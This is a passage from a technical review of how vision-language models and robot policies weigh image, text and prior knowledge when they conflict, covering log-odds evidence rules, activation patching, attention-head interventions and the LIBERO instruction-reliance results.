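| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All six models shifted weight towards the more reliable channel, though by only 11 to 82% of the ideal amount. The prompt's instruction to combine the sources doesn't explain the shift, because four of the five models tested without it shifted more than they had with it.

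A model can have a good slope and still give the image too much or too little weight overall. Qwen3-VL-32B had the best slope, but it gave a clean image a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated an exact value and should have received nearly all the weight. Poor images received too little weight. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler and left only the marker, five of the models gave the image an average weight of at most 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. These models largely ignored the hard-to-read image, even when it could still have helped a little.

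### Averaging or switching

The fitted weights do not show that the models were averaging, because 39 to 78% of the answers copied the stated midpoint. An ideal observer would also copy the sentence's value when it is exact, but it was exact in only a sixth of the combinations, so correct copying accounts for at most about 17% of all answers.

Suppose the image value is 0.40 and the text value is 0.50. A model that always averages the two with an image weight of 0.3 has a mean answer of 0.47. A model that copies the text on 70% of trials and reads the image on the rest has the same mean. If the image value is the true one, the first model is always off by about 0.07, while the second is off by 0.10 when it copies the text and nearly right when it reads the image.

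The spread of the answers separates them. If w is the image's weight, s₁ and s₂ are the errors from the image and the text, and Δ is the gap between the cues, then

variance when averaging = w²·s₁² + (1 − w)²·s₂²

variance when switching = w·s₁² + (1 − w)·s₂² + w(1 − w)·Δ²

Only the second formula contains Δ. The table uses an image error of 0.02 and assumes that the model copies the text without error.

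| Gap between the cues | Spread when averaging | Spread when switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

An experimenter can therefore widen the gap between the cues and see whether the answers spread out. A wider spread doesn't prove switching, though, because a model that always averages but weights the cues differently for each item would also produce it. A histogram can distinguish the two, since switching produces a cluster of answers at each cue with few in between, while variable averaging produces many answers in between. The exact copies that Xie and Alanwar found form a cluster at a cue, as switching would produce. Their models ran without random sampling, so the same input should always give the same answer. Any switching therefore happened between items, and some feature of the items presumably determined it.

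### When the answer is a choice

A model choosing between "red" and "green" can't give an intermediate answer from which to estimate each cue's weight. However, the log-odds between the two answers can take any value, so a rule can combine evidence on that scale. Barua and colleagues developed such a rule in October 2026.

Let s be the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer, so that a positive s favours the text. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the first answer were true, divided by how probable it would be if the second were. If the passage and the image are independent once the true answer is known, their ratios multiply and the logarithms add:

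s = eT + eV + prior

The prior is the model's log-odds when it gets only the question. The text's evidence, eT, is how far the log-odds move from the prior when the model also gets the passage. The image's evidence, eV, is how far they move from the prior when it gets the image instead of the passage. All three come from trials without a conflict. The independence assumption would fail if, for example, the passage mentioned that the photograph had a red filter, because the passage would then change what the image is evidence for.

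A model may not count the evidence at full strength when both channels are present, so Barua and colleagues gave each channel a weight:

s = bT·eT + bV·eV + prior

These weights differ from those on the ruled line, which add up to 1 and should change with reliability. Here, the evidence already reflects reliability, because a blurred image moves the log-odds less. Both weights should therefore ideally be 1 regardless of input quality, and any other value is a bias.

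Suppose the text weight bT is 0.6, the image weight bV is 0.9, the prior is 0, and the passage supplies evidence of 4. If the image supplies −3, then s = 2.4 − 2.7 = −0.3, and the model gives the image's answer with a probability of 57%. If blur weakens the image's evidence to −2, then s = 2.4 − 1.8 = +0.6, and the model gives the text's answer with a probability of 65%, even though the image has the larger weight. An experimenter who only counted answers would report a preference for images in the first case and for text in the second, but the model used the same rule in both.

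This helps explain why moderate blur barely reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's ability to read an image but sharply reduced how often the model followed the image. Weaker evidence can be enough for the right answer when nothing contradicts it, but a clear passage can still outweigh it.

### Predicting conflicts the rule has not seen

To test the rule, Barua and colleagues used 2,765 conflicts: 1,000 about scanned documents, 1,000 about everyday photographs and 765 about real-world scenes such as streets. They blurred each image at six levels and replaced words in each passage at six levels, from none to all. They fitted the weights separately for each model and dataset, using only the 11 conditions in which at most one channel was damaged. They predicted the log-odds for new items in the other 25 conditions, where both channels were damaged.

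The table gives R², the share of the variation in the log-odds that each rule predicts, averaged over the three datasets.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the channel with the stronger preference | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, with both weights at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
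| The same, plus an interaction between channels | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Fitted weights, plus a free prior weight and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The interaction term lets the passage's influence depend on how strongly the image favours an answer. Adding it barely improved the fit, which supports the independence assumption, at least for these passages.

Barua and colleagues take the failure of the first rule as evidence that models blend the channels instead of using only one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the best rule has two fitted weights and the first has none. Between the two rules without fitted weights, adding the evidence scores only about 0.03 to 0.11 higher. The researchers didn't test a switching rule with fitted weights, but they did try a random forest, which averages many decision trees and could have learned such a rule from the same measurements.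 Its R² was at most 0.015 higher than that of the fitted sum, so a switching rule is unlikely to describe the log-odds much better.

A model could blend evidence and still produce the copied midpoints on the ruled line. If it adds up the evidence for "0.40" and for "0.50" as separate candidate answers, it will usually output whichever has the higher total. Neither channel supports "0.45" much, so the blending would show in the probabilities but not in the answer. This is a conjecture, since the two studies used different models and tasks. Recording the probabilities of several answers in the ruled-line experiment would test it.

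A good fit might depend on something peculiar to blurred images and scrambled words, so Barua and colleagues made a second set of inputs. They blacked out pixels instead of blurring the image, and rewrote the passages to stay fluent but give less and less support for their answer. One passage began with a skier whose skis clearly displayed the brand name "Rossignol". Later versions mentioned partial lettering, then a traditional French brand, and finally no brand.

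The researchers measured the evidence again but kept the old weights. For each of the four models, the R² of the resulting predictions was within about 0.02 of the R² from weights fitted to the new damage. This is the best reason to treat the weights as more than a summary of one experiment. But the weights vary between datasets, so a different kind of question needs a new fit. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the ratio of text weight to image weight was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs.

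### Stronger evidence or a heavier weight

For every model and dataset, the average text evidence on undamaged inputs was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence. The passages mostly state their answer outright, whereas a model has to interpret an image. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the image more weight than the text on all three datasets, with text-to-image weight ratios between 0.56 and 0.68. Gemma3-4B weighted the two about equally or favoured text slightly.

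The table shows the averages for Qwen3.5-4B on undamaged inputs, with each weight multiplied by its evidence.

| Dataset | Text | Image | Prior | Predicted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.542 × 4.357 = 2.36 | 0.820 × −3.029 = −2.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | 0.426 × 6.130 = 2.61 | 0.756 × −3.012 = −2.28 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Real-world scenes | 0.477 × 4.768 = 2.27 | 0.707 × −1.653 = −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

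On real-world scenes, the model follows the text on average, even though the image has about one and a half times the text's weight. The image evidence is weak partly because the model misreads some scenes. When given only the image, it favoured the intended answer on 80% of scenes and 90% of documents.

Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" reported by Deng and colleagues is largely a result of stronger textual evidence. Their data support this in the sense that these models don't need a heavy text weight to follow text. But "evidence" here means how far a channel moves the model's own answer, and the calculation doesn't check whether it should move that far. If a model became 98% sure of whatever any passage asserted, however unreliable the source, its text evidence would be about 4 on every item. With equal weights, the fitted rule would show no bias, because the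 model's excessive trust in text would be counted in the evidence instead of the weight.

The fitted rule can show whether a model treats a channel differently when a second channel is present, which is a narrower question than whether the model trusts text too much. To answer the broader question, an experimenter would have to compare the model's confidence with how often such passages are true. The experimenter can't make that comparison with the conflicting passages, because they are false by design.

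### How far to trust the weights

Most of the fitted weights are below 1 for both channels, as if the models partly discounted each source when the other was present. Part of this could be a statistical artefact. If the single-channel measurements contain random error, some of their variation is unrelated to the model's evidence, and a regression underestimates the weights.

In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) corrected for this in a separate test of the same kind of rule. They asked each two-choice question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and used the difference between the two results to estimate the measurement error. In simulations with true weights of 0.7 for the image and 1.6 for the text, ordinary regression gave 0.45 and 1.20, while the corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64. The table shows their results for four open-weight models on 2,000 items.

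| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight / image weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

The weights stayed below 1 after the correction, and the measured error was small, so the discount seems real. However, comparing two option orders detects only errors caused by the order, and would miss an error that was the same in both.

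The smaller biases that Barua and colleagues found are less certain. When they fitted the rule to averages over many items, which reduces random error, the text-to-image ratio for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real-world scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09, and its confidence interval included 1. The ratios for Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash hardly changed, although the weights themselves rose and the image weights were about 1.

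Both studies also put the image before the text in every prompt. Some models follow whichever source comes later, so the measured text weight may partly reflect the text's position. Fitting the rule again with the order reversed would separate the effect of position from the model's reliance on text.

Gemma3-4B shows how the format of an answer can interfere with the measurement. Its R² of 0.69 was the lowest of the four models, and it was only 0.61 on real-world scenes. The larger Gemma3-12B fitted somewhat better, at 0.76. Gemma3-4B readily generated "No" but gave almost no probability to "no", so a comparison of lowercase answers could reflect capitalization as well as which answer the model favored. Starting its reply with "The answer is" raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers, at the point where they first differ, from 0.00000003 to 0.595. Barua and colleagues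 used that opening in the reported results, so any remaining misfit has another cause.

For all four models, the log-odds were also an imperfect predictor of the model's choice after reasoning. Barua and colleagues let the models reason briefly before choosing, and kept the cases in which the choice didn't depend on the option letters. The log-odds predicted 75 to 82% of those choices, and 82 to 94% in the one-third of cases with the strongest preferences.

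### Priors and single decisions

A model's prior towards one answer can look like a preference for a channel. Basavaraj and Chandel checked for this by reversing each conflict. For example, in one item the image shows a dog while the document says it is a cat, and in the paired item the image shows a cat while the document says it is a dog. A model that answers "cat" both times appears to follow the text once and the image once, but it may just favour "cat". The four models gave the same answer to both items in 28 to 41% of 816 pairs.

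In the log-odds rule, let d be the strength of the weighted text evidence minus that of the weighted image evidence, and let p be the prior log-odds of "cat" over "dog". Assume d and p are the same in both items. The log-odds for the text's answer are then d + p in the item where the text claims a cat and d − p in the item where it claims a dog. The model says "cat" both times whenever p is greater than |d|. A high share of repeated answers can therefore come from strong priors or from evidence so evenly matched that even a weak prior determines the answer.

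Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied the prior more directly, using images that contradict what a model expects. In one, an eagle sits on a pirate's shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They fitted

log-odds that the image wins = a·log(clarity) − b·(strength of prior) + c

where clarity depends only on the amount of blur or noise, and the strength of the prior is the model's preference for the expected answer when it has no image. On ten of the 11 open models, both a and b were reliably above zero. The exception was Gemma3-12B, whose prior weight was not clearly above zero in the main analysis. In 11 of 13 fits, any interaction between the two stayed within a limit that the researchers had set in advance, so clarity and prior strength again seem to add.

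But the two terms explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in which side won. This measure isn't directly comparable with R² for log-odds, but the gap is large, and the difference in method is a likely reason. Barua and colleagues measured how strongly each image moved the model. Vankadaru and DuTell used the amount of blur, which can be the same for a large eagle in the foreground and a small one in shadow. The amount of blur can predict a trend across many images, but predicting a single decision requires knowing how strong the evidence in that image is.

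Blur has to be measured in the picture the model receives, after any resizing. Three of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. The weight on clarity for these models was between −0.01 and 0.07 when the researchers blurred the full-size pictures, but rose to between 0.31 and 0.33 when they shrank the pictures first. From the first result alone, an experimenter would have wrongly concluded that the models ignore image quality.

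Fitting the full rule of Barua and colleagues requires the probabilities of particular answers, which some companies don't provide. Basavaraj and Chandel couldn't calculate log-odds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they could report only that about 34% of its answers followed the false document. Vankadaru and DuTell fitted their rule to wins and losses instead. They found that clearer images won more often on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but they had to take the strength of the prior from the open models.

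### Relative uncertainty and hesitation between layers

An earlier account, *When Modalities Conflict*, from November 2025, used uncertainty instead of evidence. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next word and grows as the probability spreads over more. If Ht is the entropy with the text alone and Hv the entropy with the image alone, then

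relative uncertainty = 2(Ht − Hv) / (Ht + Hv)

The value ranges from −2, when only the image leaves the model uncertain, to 2, when only the text does. The experiment varied the difficulty of the image and the text separately. In harder images, the coloured shape appeared among as many as 70 others. Harder texts gave the colour indirectly, for example by saying that a square had the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings, which are blue.

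In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as the text became more uncertain relative to the image. The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed each channel half the time. It was negative for the Qwen models, so the text had to be clearer than the image for them to follow it half the time. It was near zero or positive for the LLaVA models.

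Ranking models by balance point can give the opposite order from ranking them by preference rate. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but mainly because more of the images were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, so the text needed a larger advantage before the model followed it.

This resembles the log-odds rule, in which the channels balance, apart from the prior, when the ratio of their evidence offsets the ratio of their weights. A balance point here also corresponds to a ratio. A value of −0.5, for example, means that the text's entropy is 60% of the image's. But the entropy measure is cruder. Entropies of 0.001 and 0.01 give the same relative uncertainty (about −1.64) as entropies of 0.1 and 1, although the model is almost certain of both answers in the first case. Entropy also doesn't show which answer a channel supports, so it can't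 separate a channel's evidence from the prior.

The balance point is stable only within a dataset. *When Modalities Conflict* describes it as a stable, inherent preference, but the paper's own curves show it moving substantially between datasets. The downward trend is the more general finding, since it appeared in every dataset.

The same study looked for signs of indecision inside the models. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and applying the final output step to an earlier layer shows which answer the model would have given at that point. The study counted how often the leading answer switched between the text's and the image's from one layer to the next. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched an average of 1.43 times for conflicts near the balance point and 0.71 times for the others. Switches were rare in a control condition where the text described a different object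 and so didn't contradict the image, averaging 0.35 per item in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The paper presents these oscillations as the mechanism behind the model's hesitation, but they could instead be a by-product of close scores. If two answers have nearly equal log-odds throughout the network, small fluctuations from layer to layer will keep reversing their order, even if none of the reversals affects the outcome. Counting reversals can't distinguish these possibilities. An experiment would have to change the activity at a particular layer and check whether the final answer changes.

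## Where in the network the conflict is settled

A model that is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow" could have gone wrong in two ways. In an encoding failure, its internal activity contains no usable information about the blue color. In an arbitration failure, that information is present, but the model's stored knowledge about bananas determines the answer instead. A better image encoder might fix an encoding failure but would do little for an arbitration failure.

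Behaviour can only partly show whether a model lost a cue early or discarded it late. If changing the banana from yellow to blue shifts the log-odds of the answer, some information about the colour must have reached the output. If the log-odds barely move, either could have happened, and more trials of the same kind won't show which. Single-channel controls can't distinguish them either, because a model that can interpret a picture on its own may still lose its content when a contradictory caption is present. Researchers therefore examine the network itself, which limits them to open-weight models.

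### Reading, copying and adding activations

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and a text into word fragments. Each patch or fragment has a position in the input, and at every layer each position has an activation, which is a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads move information between positions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, for example, has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The model computes the next word of its answer from the last position, called the answer position.

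A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the banana's colour, from the model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on a yellow banana (the donor run) and on a blue one (the recipient run), then repeat the blue-banana run with some of its activations replaced by the donor's. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure the effect as

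restoration = (d_patched − d_recipient) / (d_donor − d_recipient)

where d is the log-odds of "yellow" against "blue". If d is −3 for the blue banana, +5 for the yellow one and +1 after patching, the restoration is 4/8 = 0.5. A value of 1 means that the copied activations fully reproduced the donor's preference, and 0 means that they had no effect.

Steering adds a fixed direction to a model's activations. Zhang and colleagues, who built the MC² benchmark, found such a direction by giving a model pairs of prompts, one telling it to rely on the image and the other on the text. They averaged the differences between the resulting activations, rescaled the average, and added it at every position in a chosen layer. Qwen2-VL-7B then followed the image on 48% of MC² items, up from 15%. Telling the model to use the image, without steering, raised the share to 32%. Adding too large a vector produced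 repetitive, meaningless text.

### Whether the overruled cue is still there

In the July 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, four 7-billion-parameter models each saw a picture with a false caption and had to report the content of one or the other. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often named the object in the picture when asked about the caption. Yet on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, probes recovered both the pictured and the captioned object with high accuracy from all four models, whichever channel the question was about.

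Another probe predicted whether the picture and caption agreed, with accuracy close to 100% in the final layers. Accuracy peaked later than it did for the picture and caption separately, as expected if the model must represent both before comparing them. But a model can contain this information without using it. In the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier, other models mentioned conflicts between image and text as little as 3% of the time.

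Hua and colleagues then sorted the activations into clusters to see whether they grouped more by picture or by caption. Models were more accurate when the final layer grouped more strongly by the channel they had to report, with a correlation of 0.94. This correlation is weaker evidence about the cause than it appears, because the model computes its answer directly from the final layer. Activations that lead to the same answer are likely to be similar there, however the model reached that answer.

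*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct test by comparing each model's successes with its failures. It covers ten models, most with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and 493 pictures of recoloured objects. The colour in the picture outscored the object's usual colour on 58 to 96% of items, depending on the model. The researchers measured the distance between each model's activations for the recoloured object and for the ordinary one, at a layer before the pictured colour began to outscore the usual one.

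If failures came from weak encoding, this distance should be smaller when the model gave the usual colour. It was significantly smaller in only one of the ten models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and significantly larger in three. In the seven models for which the paper reports probe results, the probes' average confidence differed by at most 0.022 between items on which the model followed the picture and items on which it didn't. The colour therefore seems to have been about as available in the failures as in the successes.

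The models may not have used the information the probes found. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) identifies this gap as a main limitation of the method. A probe can also succeed by using something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a text classifier that did not use a particular concept. A probe for that concept performed at chance when the concept was unrelated to the classifier's task, but improved as the two became correlated, because it could use features meant for the task. A recoloured banana may likewise differ from the original in more than its colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better rule out such correlated features.

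Changing the activations is a stronger test than probing them, and the two can give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes were informative in two multimodal models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along the probe's direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B but no reliable effect in BAGEL.

### Heads that change which channel wins

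Hua and colleagues looked for attention heads that affect which channel Qwen2.5-VL reports. At the answer position, they multiplied the output of one head at a time by factors between −10 and 10. Some heads, which they call router heads, favoured whichever channel the question named. Others always favoured the picture, and others always favoured the caption. The table shows the percentage of correct reports when they amplified one head of each kind tenfold. CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small photographs.

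| Head amplified | Picture, Pascal VOC | Picture, CIFAR-10 | Caption, Pascal VOC | Caption, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 34.5 | 86.0 | 98.3 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 44.5 | 92.3 | 98.1 |
| Picture head | 96.3 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 90.5 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 24.8 | 96.3 | 99.3 |

The researchers found these heads using Pascal VOC, so the similar pattern on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that the heads have a general function. However, amplifying a head tenfold shows only that it can influence the report, not how much it contributes at its normal strength. Even with the best intervention, the model still misreported more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so no single head explains its preference for captions.

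*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied conflicts between pictures and stored knowledge in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, the probability of "moon" fell to 17% and that of "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 such items, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the completion from stored knowledge only 27% of the time when it had the picture.

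The researchers then selected the 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer and the 20 that most favoured the stored one. The picture-favouring heads directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with an average of 22% across the model. When the researchers reduced this attention and increased the other group's attention to the text, the share of stored-knowledge answers rose to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%. In Gemma3-12B, the share rose as high as 83%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Applying the same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect, so the result depends on which heads the researchers alter.

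Other studies have also found small groups of influential heads. Pan and colleagues used one such group to steer answers towards either the image or the text. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) distinguished heads that push a model towards a false statement in the text from heads that resist it.

Ortu and colleagues conclude that their picture-favouring heads affect the model's answers specifically when there is a conflict, because suppressing these heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. The questions did require the picture, since removing it reduced accuracy to chance. But the heads might still contribute to ordinary answers. If other heads carry the same information, suppressing only these would change nothing, which is the overdetermination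 problem again, this time inside the network. A better test would be to suppress larger groups of heads until POPE accuracy fell, then check whether these 20 had made a difference.

### Changing the evidence or changing the question

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with one of two questions. "What color is this strawberry?" calls for the colour in the picture, while "What color are most strawberries?" calls for stored knowledge. The models answered the "this" question correctly more than 80% of the time. On the "most" question, their accuracy was 84 to 87% with ordinary pictures but only 38 to 47% with recoloured ones, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

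The researchers tracked each answer through the network by applying the final output step to earlier layers. They report that the answer from stored knowledge leads at first and that the answer from the picture overtakes it in the middle-to-late layers. This pattern fits some models much better than others. On the colour questions about "most" objects, the lead changed at least once on 58% of items in LLaVA-NeXT, but on only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

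They also steered the models with the average difference between activations for the "this" and "most" questions. On colour items that the models had answered incorrectly, steering towards the picture changed 90–94% of answers, and steering towards stored knowledge changed 46–57%. On questions about which of two objects was bigger, steering towards the picture changed 67–86% of answers, and steering towards stored knowledge changed 28–52%.

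These effects are large, but their meaning depends on how the researchers made the direction. The picture was the same under both questions, so the direction represents a difference between the questions. Adding it may make the model treat a question about "most strawberries" as one about "this strawberry". That would change the answer without changing how the model weighs a picture against its knowledge when the question is fixed.

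The same ambiguity affects the work of Lietzow and colleagues. They patched activations between runs that used the same recoloured picture but different questions, one about the object's colour "here" and the other about its usual colour. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, using only items on which the model had given the intended answer to both questions. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of the heads had an unusually large effect.

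Patching shows that a component is sufficient to change an answer in that setting. To test whether the heads were also necessary, Lietzow and colleagues ablated those that promoted the donor's answer by setting their outputs to zero. Between 68 and 96% of the stored-knowledge answers then changed to the colour in the picture, while at most 7.5% of the picture-based answers changed. They conclude that models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it.

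Alternatively, some of these heads may carry the meaning of "usually", so that without them the model answers the question about "here". The paper acknowledges that its comparison might partly reflect the prompts. A follow-up check kept the question fixed, changed the picture instead, and selected heads again. Ablating these heads changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the picture-based answers. Following the picture can therefore depend on particular heads too, at least in some models, although it still seems harder to disrupt than following stored knowledge. The paper suggests crossing both questions with both pictures to look for heads whose effect in a conflict is larger than the separate effects of question and picture would predict.

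### When patching must succeed

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoided the problem of changing the question by asking the same one in both runs. Their donor run showed an ordinary yellow banana, and their recipient run showed a blue one. Replacing the recipient run's activations at every position in one chosen layer with those from the donor run switched 60 to 84% of answers from the picture's colour to the usual one. They treat this as causal evidence that the layer affects the decision.

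However, this result would be expected at almost any layer. Each layer takes its input from the previous layer's activations. Once the researcher has replaced all the activations at one layer, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the yellow-banana run, so they must produce the same first word. The paper also reports that no answer switched from the usual colour to the picture's, and presents this as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. But every donor picture showed the usual colour, so there was no reason for an answer to switch the other way.

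In tests on 100 pictures per model, replacing only the image positions switched 51 to 84 answers, while replacing only the text positions switched at most two. Replacing only the answer position also had almost no effect. The information about colour was therefore still mostly in the image positions at the layers tested, and later layers could retrieve it from there. Qwen2-VL-7B was a partial exception. Replacing all positions switched 82 answers, replacing only the image positions switched 57, and replacing only the text positions switched none. About 25 answers therefore switched only when both sets of positions were replaced.

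A partial patch can change the model's answer without showing where the conflict is settled. For example, replacing the image positions before the first layer is equivalent to swapping the pictures. It would change many answers, even though no layer has processed the conflict yet.

Steering had a much smaller effect in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments than in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They steered with the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures, and tested three models that already reported the picture's colour 84 to 88% of the time. The largest increase was 3.8 percentage points, in InternVL2-8B, from intervening at layer 3. Intervening near the layer where the picture's answer took the lead gained at most 0.3 points. The best layer for changing an answer can therefore be well before the layer where the change becomes visible.

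### Several locations in one model

The studies broadly agree that information about the losing cue is often still present, and that altering a small part of the network can change which cue wins. Most also place important steps in the middle or later layers. But they disagree about where the model settles the conflict, and results from four of them differ even for the same model, LLaVA-NeXT.

| Study | What the researchers located | Place in LLaVA-NeXT's 32 layers |
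|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | The picture's answer takes a stable lead | About layer 13 |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Steering towards the picture works best, for colour | Layers 16 to 19 |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | The image's effect moves to the answer position | About layers 19 to 23 |
| Ortu and colleagues | Attention most strongly favours the picture's answer | The last four layers |

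These results may be compatible, because each study located a different event. Information has to reach the answer position before a head can use it there to favour a word, and that word may lead for several layers before the model outputs it. The earliest location is the hardest to interpret, because applying the final output step to a middle layer gives only an approximate reading. The reading also depends on which spellings of an answer are counted. In BLIP-2, the picture's answer had an average rank of 170 among possible next words when Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted one spelling, but 2.8 when they counted six variants.

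The movement of information between positions may also explain why stored knowledge often appears first. Vankadaru and DuTell used patching on LLaVA models and found that the image's effect was entirely in the image positions up to layer 11 and entirely in the answer position by layer 28. Before the transfer, the answer position may favour "red" because the question mentions a strawberry and information about the colour in the picture has not yet arrived. An early lead for "red" would then reflect this delay rather than stored knowledge outweighing the image. The changes of lead between layers described in the previous section could have the same cause.

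### Patching when the cues agree

Patching requires a donor run and a recipient run with different log-odds. If the log-odds are the same, the denominator of the restoration formula is zero, and we usually learn nothing from copying activations between the runs. Conflict experiments supply suitable pairs, because changing one channel while holding the other fixed often changes the answer. They also identify the items on which the model prefers one channel over the other, so we know which items have a preference to explain.

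The two runs can give the same answer, as long as their log-odds differ. This let Vankadaru and DuTell study pictures that agreed with the answer the model would have given from the text alone. They compared each picture with a version edited to grey, which could weaken the model's preference without reversing it. In all three models tested, the image's effect moved to the answer position at about the same depth as when the image and text conflicted.

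This is more direct evidence about ordinary inputs than a conflict trial gives, but it comes from only 19 to 43 pictures per model, and the margins of error allow for a moderate difference. The researchers also included only pictures for which the grey edit shifted the log-odds by at least 0.5. The result therefore suggests that when the image contributes to an answer, its information follows a similar route with or without a conflict. It doesn't show how often the image contributes when stored knowledge alone would have been enough to answer.

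## Instruction against scene in robot policies

A robot that puts the soup in the basket when asked may be following the instruction, or it may have learned to pick the soup whenever it sees that arrangement of groceries. Robot training data often make these explanations hard to separate, because people tend to record many demonstrations of one task in one scene.

LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, is divided into four suites. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own target and its own surrounding objects. In LIBERO-Spatial, the tasks share a goal but start with the objects in different places. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks, each with its own scene. LIBERO-Goal is the only suite in which ten tasks share one scene, so a policy needs the instruction to know which task to do.

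*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) tests three policies on LIBERO with and without instructions. Two, π0 and π0.5, come from the company Physical Intelligence. Each cell gives the percentage of successful trials with the instruction, then without it.

| Policy | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 / 98.2 | 97.6 / 83.2 | 94.5 / 85.0 | 97.9 / 10.0 |
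| π0.5 | 98.2 / 56.6 | 98.8 / 68.2 | 92.4 / 71.6 | 98.0 / 10.2 |
| π0 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 96.8 / 28.0 | 85.2 / 15.6 | 95.8 / 3.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT's 98% success on the Object suite is not evidence that it follows instructions, because it did equally well with no instruction. π0's success fell, which could mean that it relies on the instruction, but an empty instruction is also an unusual input and could disrupt a policy for that reason alone.

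### When the instruction adds no information

Let a be the action in a demonstration, ℓ the instruction and v the camera image. The conditional mutual information between the instruction and the action, given the image, is

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

where H is entropy, measured here in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The formula gives the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action once the image is known.

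Suppose a dataset contains two tasks, opening a cabinet and picking up a bottle, and the image and instruction together always determine the correct action. The table leaves out small variations in movement.

| Training data | Uncertainty about the action from the image alone | Information the instruction adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every scene has both objects, and the tasks are equally common | 1 bit | 1 bit |
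| Every scene has both objects, but 95% of demonstrations open the cabinet | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Half of the scenes have only the cabinet, and half have only the bottle | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the last row, the image already determines the task, so the instruction adds nothing. More generally, the information it adds can't exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. *APT* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, shows that if H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the best policy using only images has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy using both images and instructions. When ε is small, training therefore does little to favor a policy that uses the instruction.

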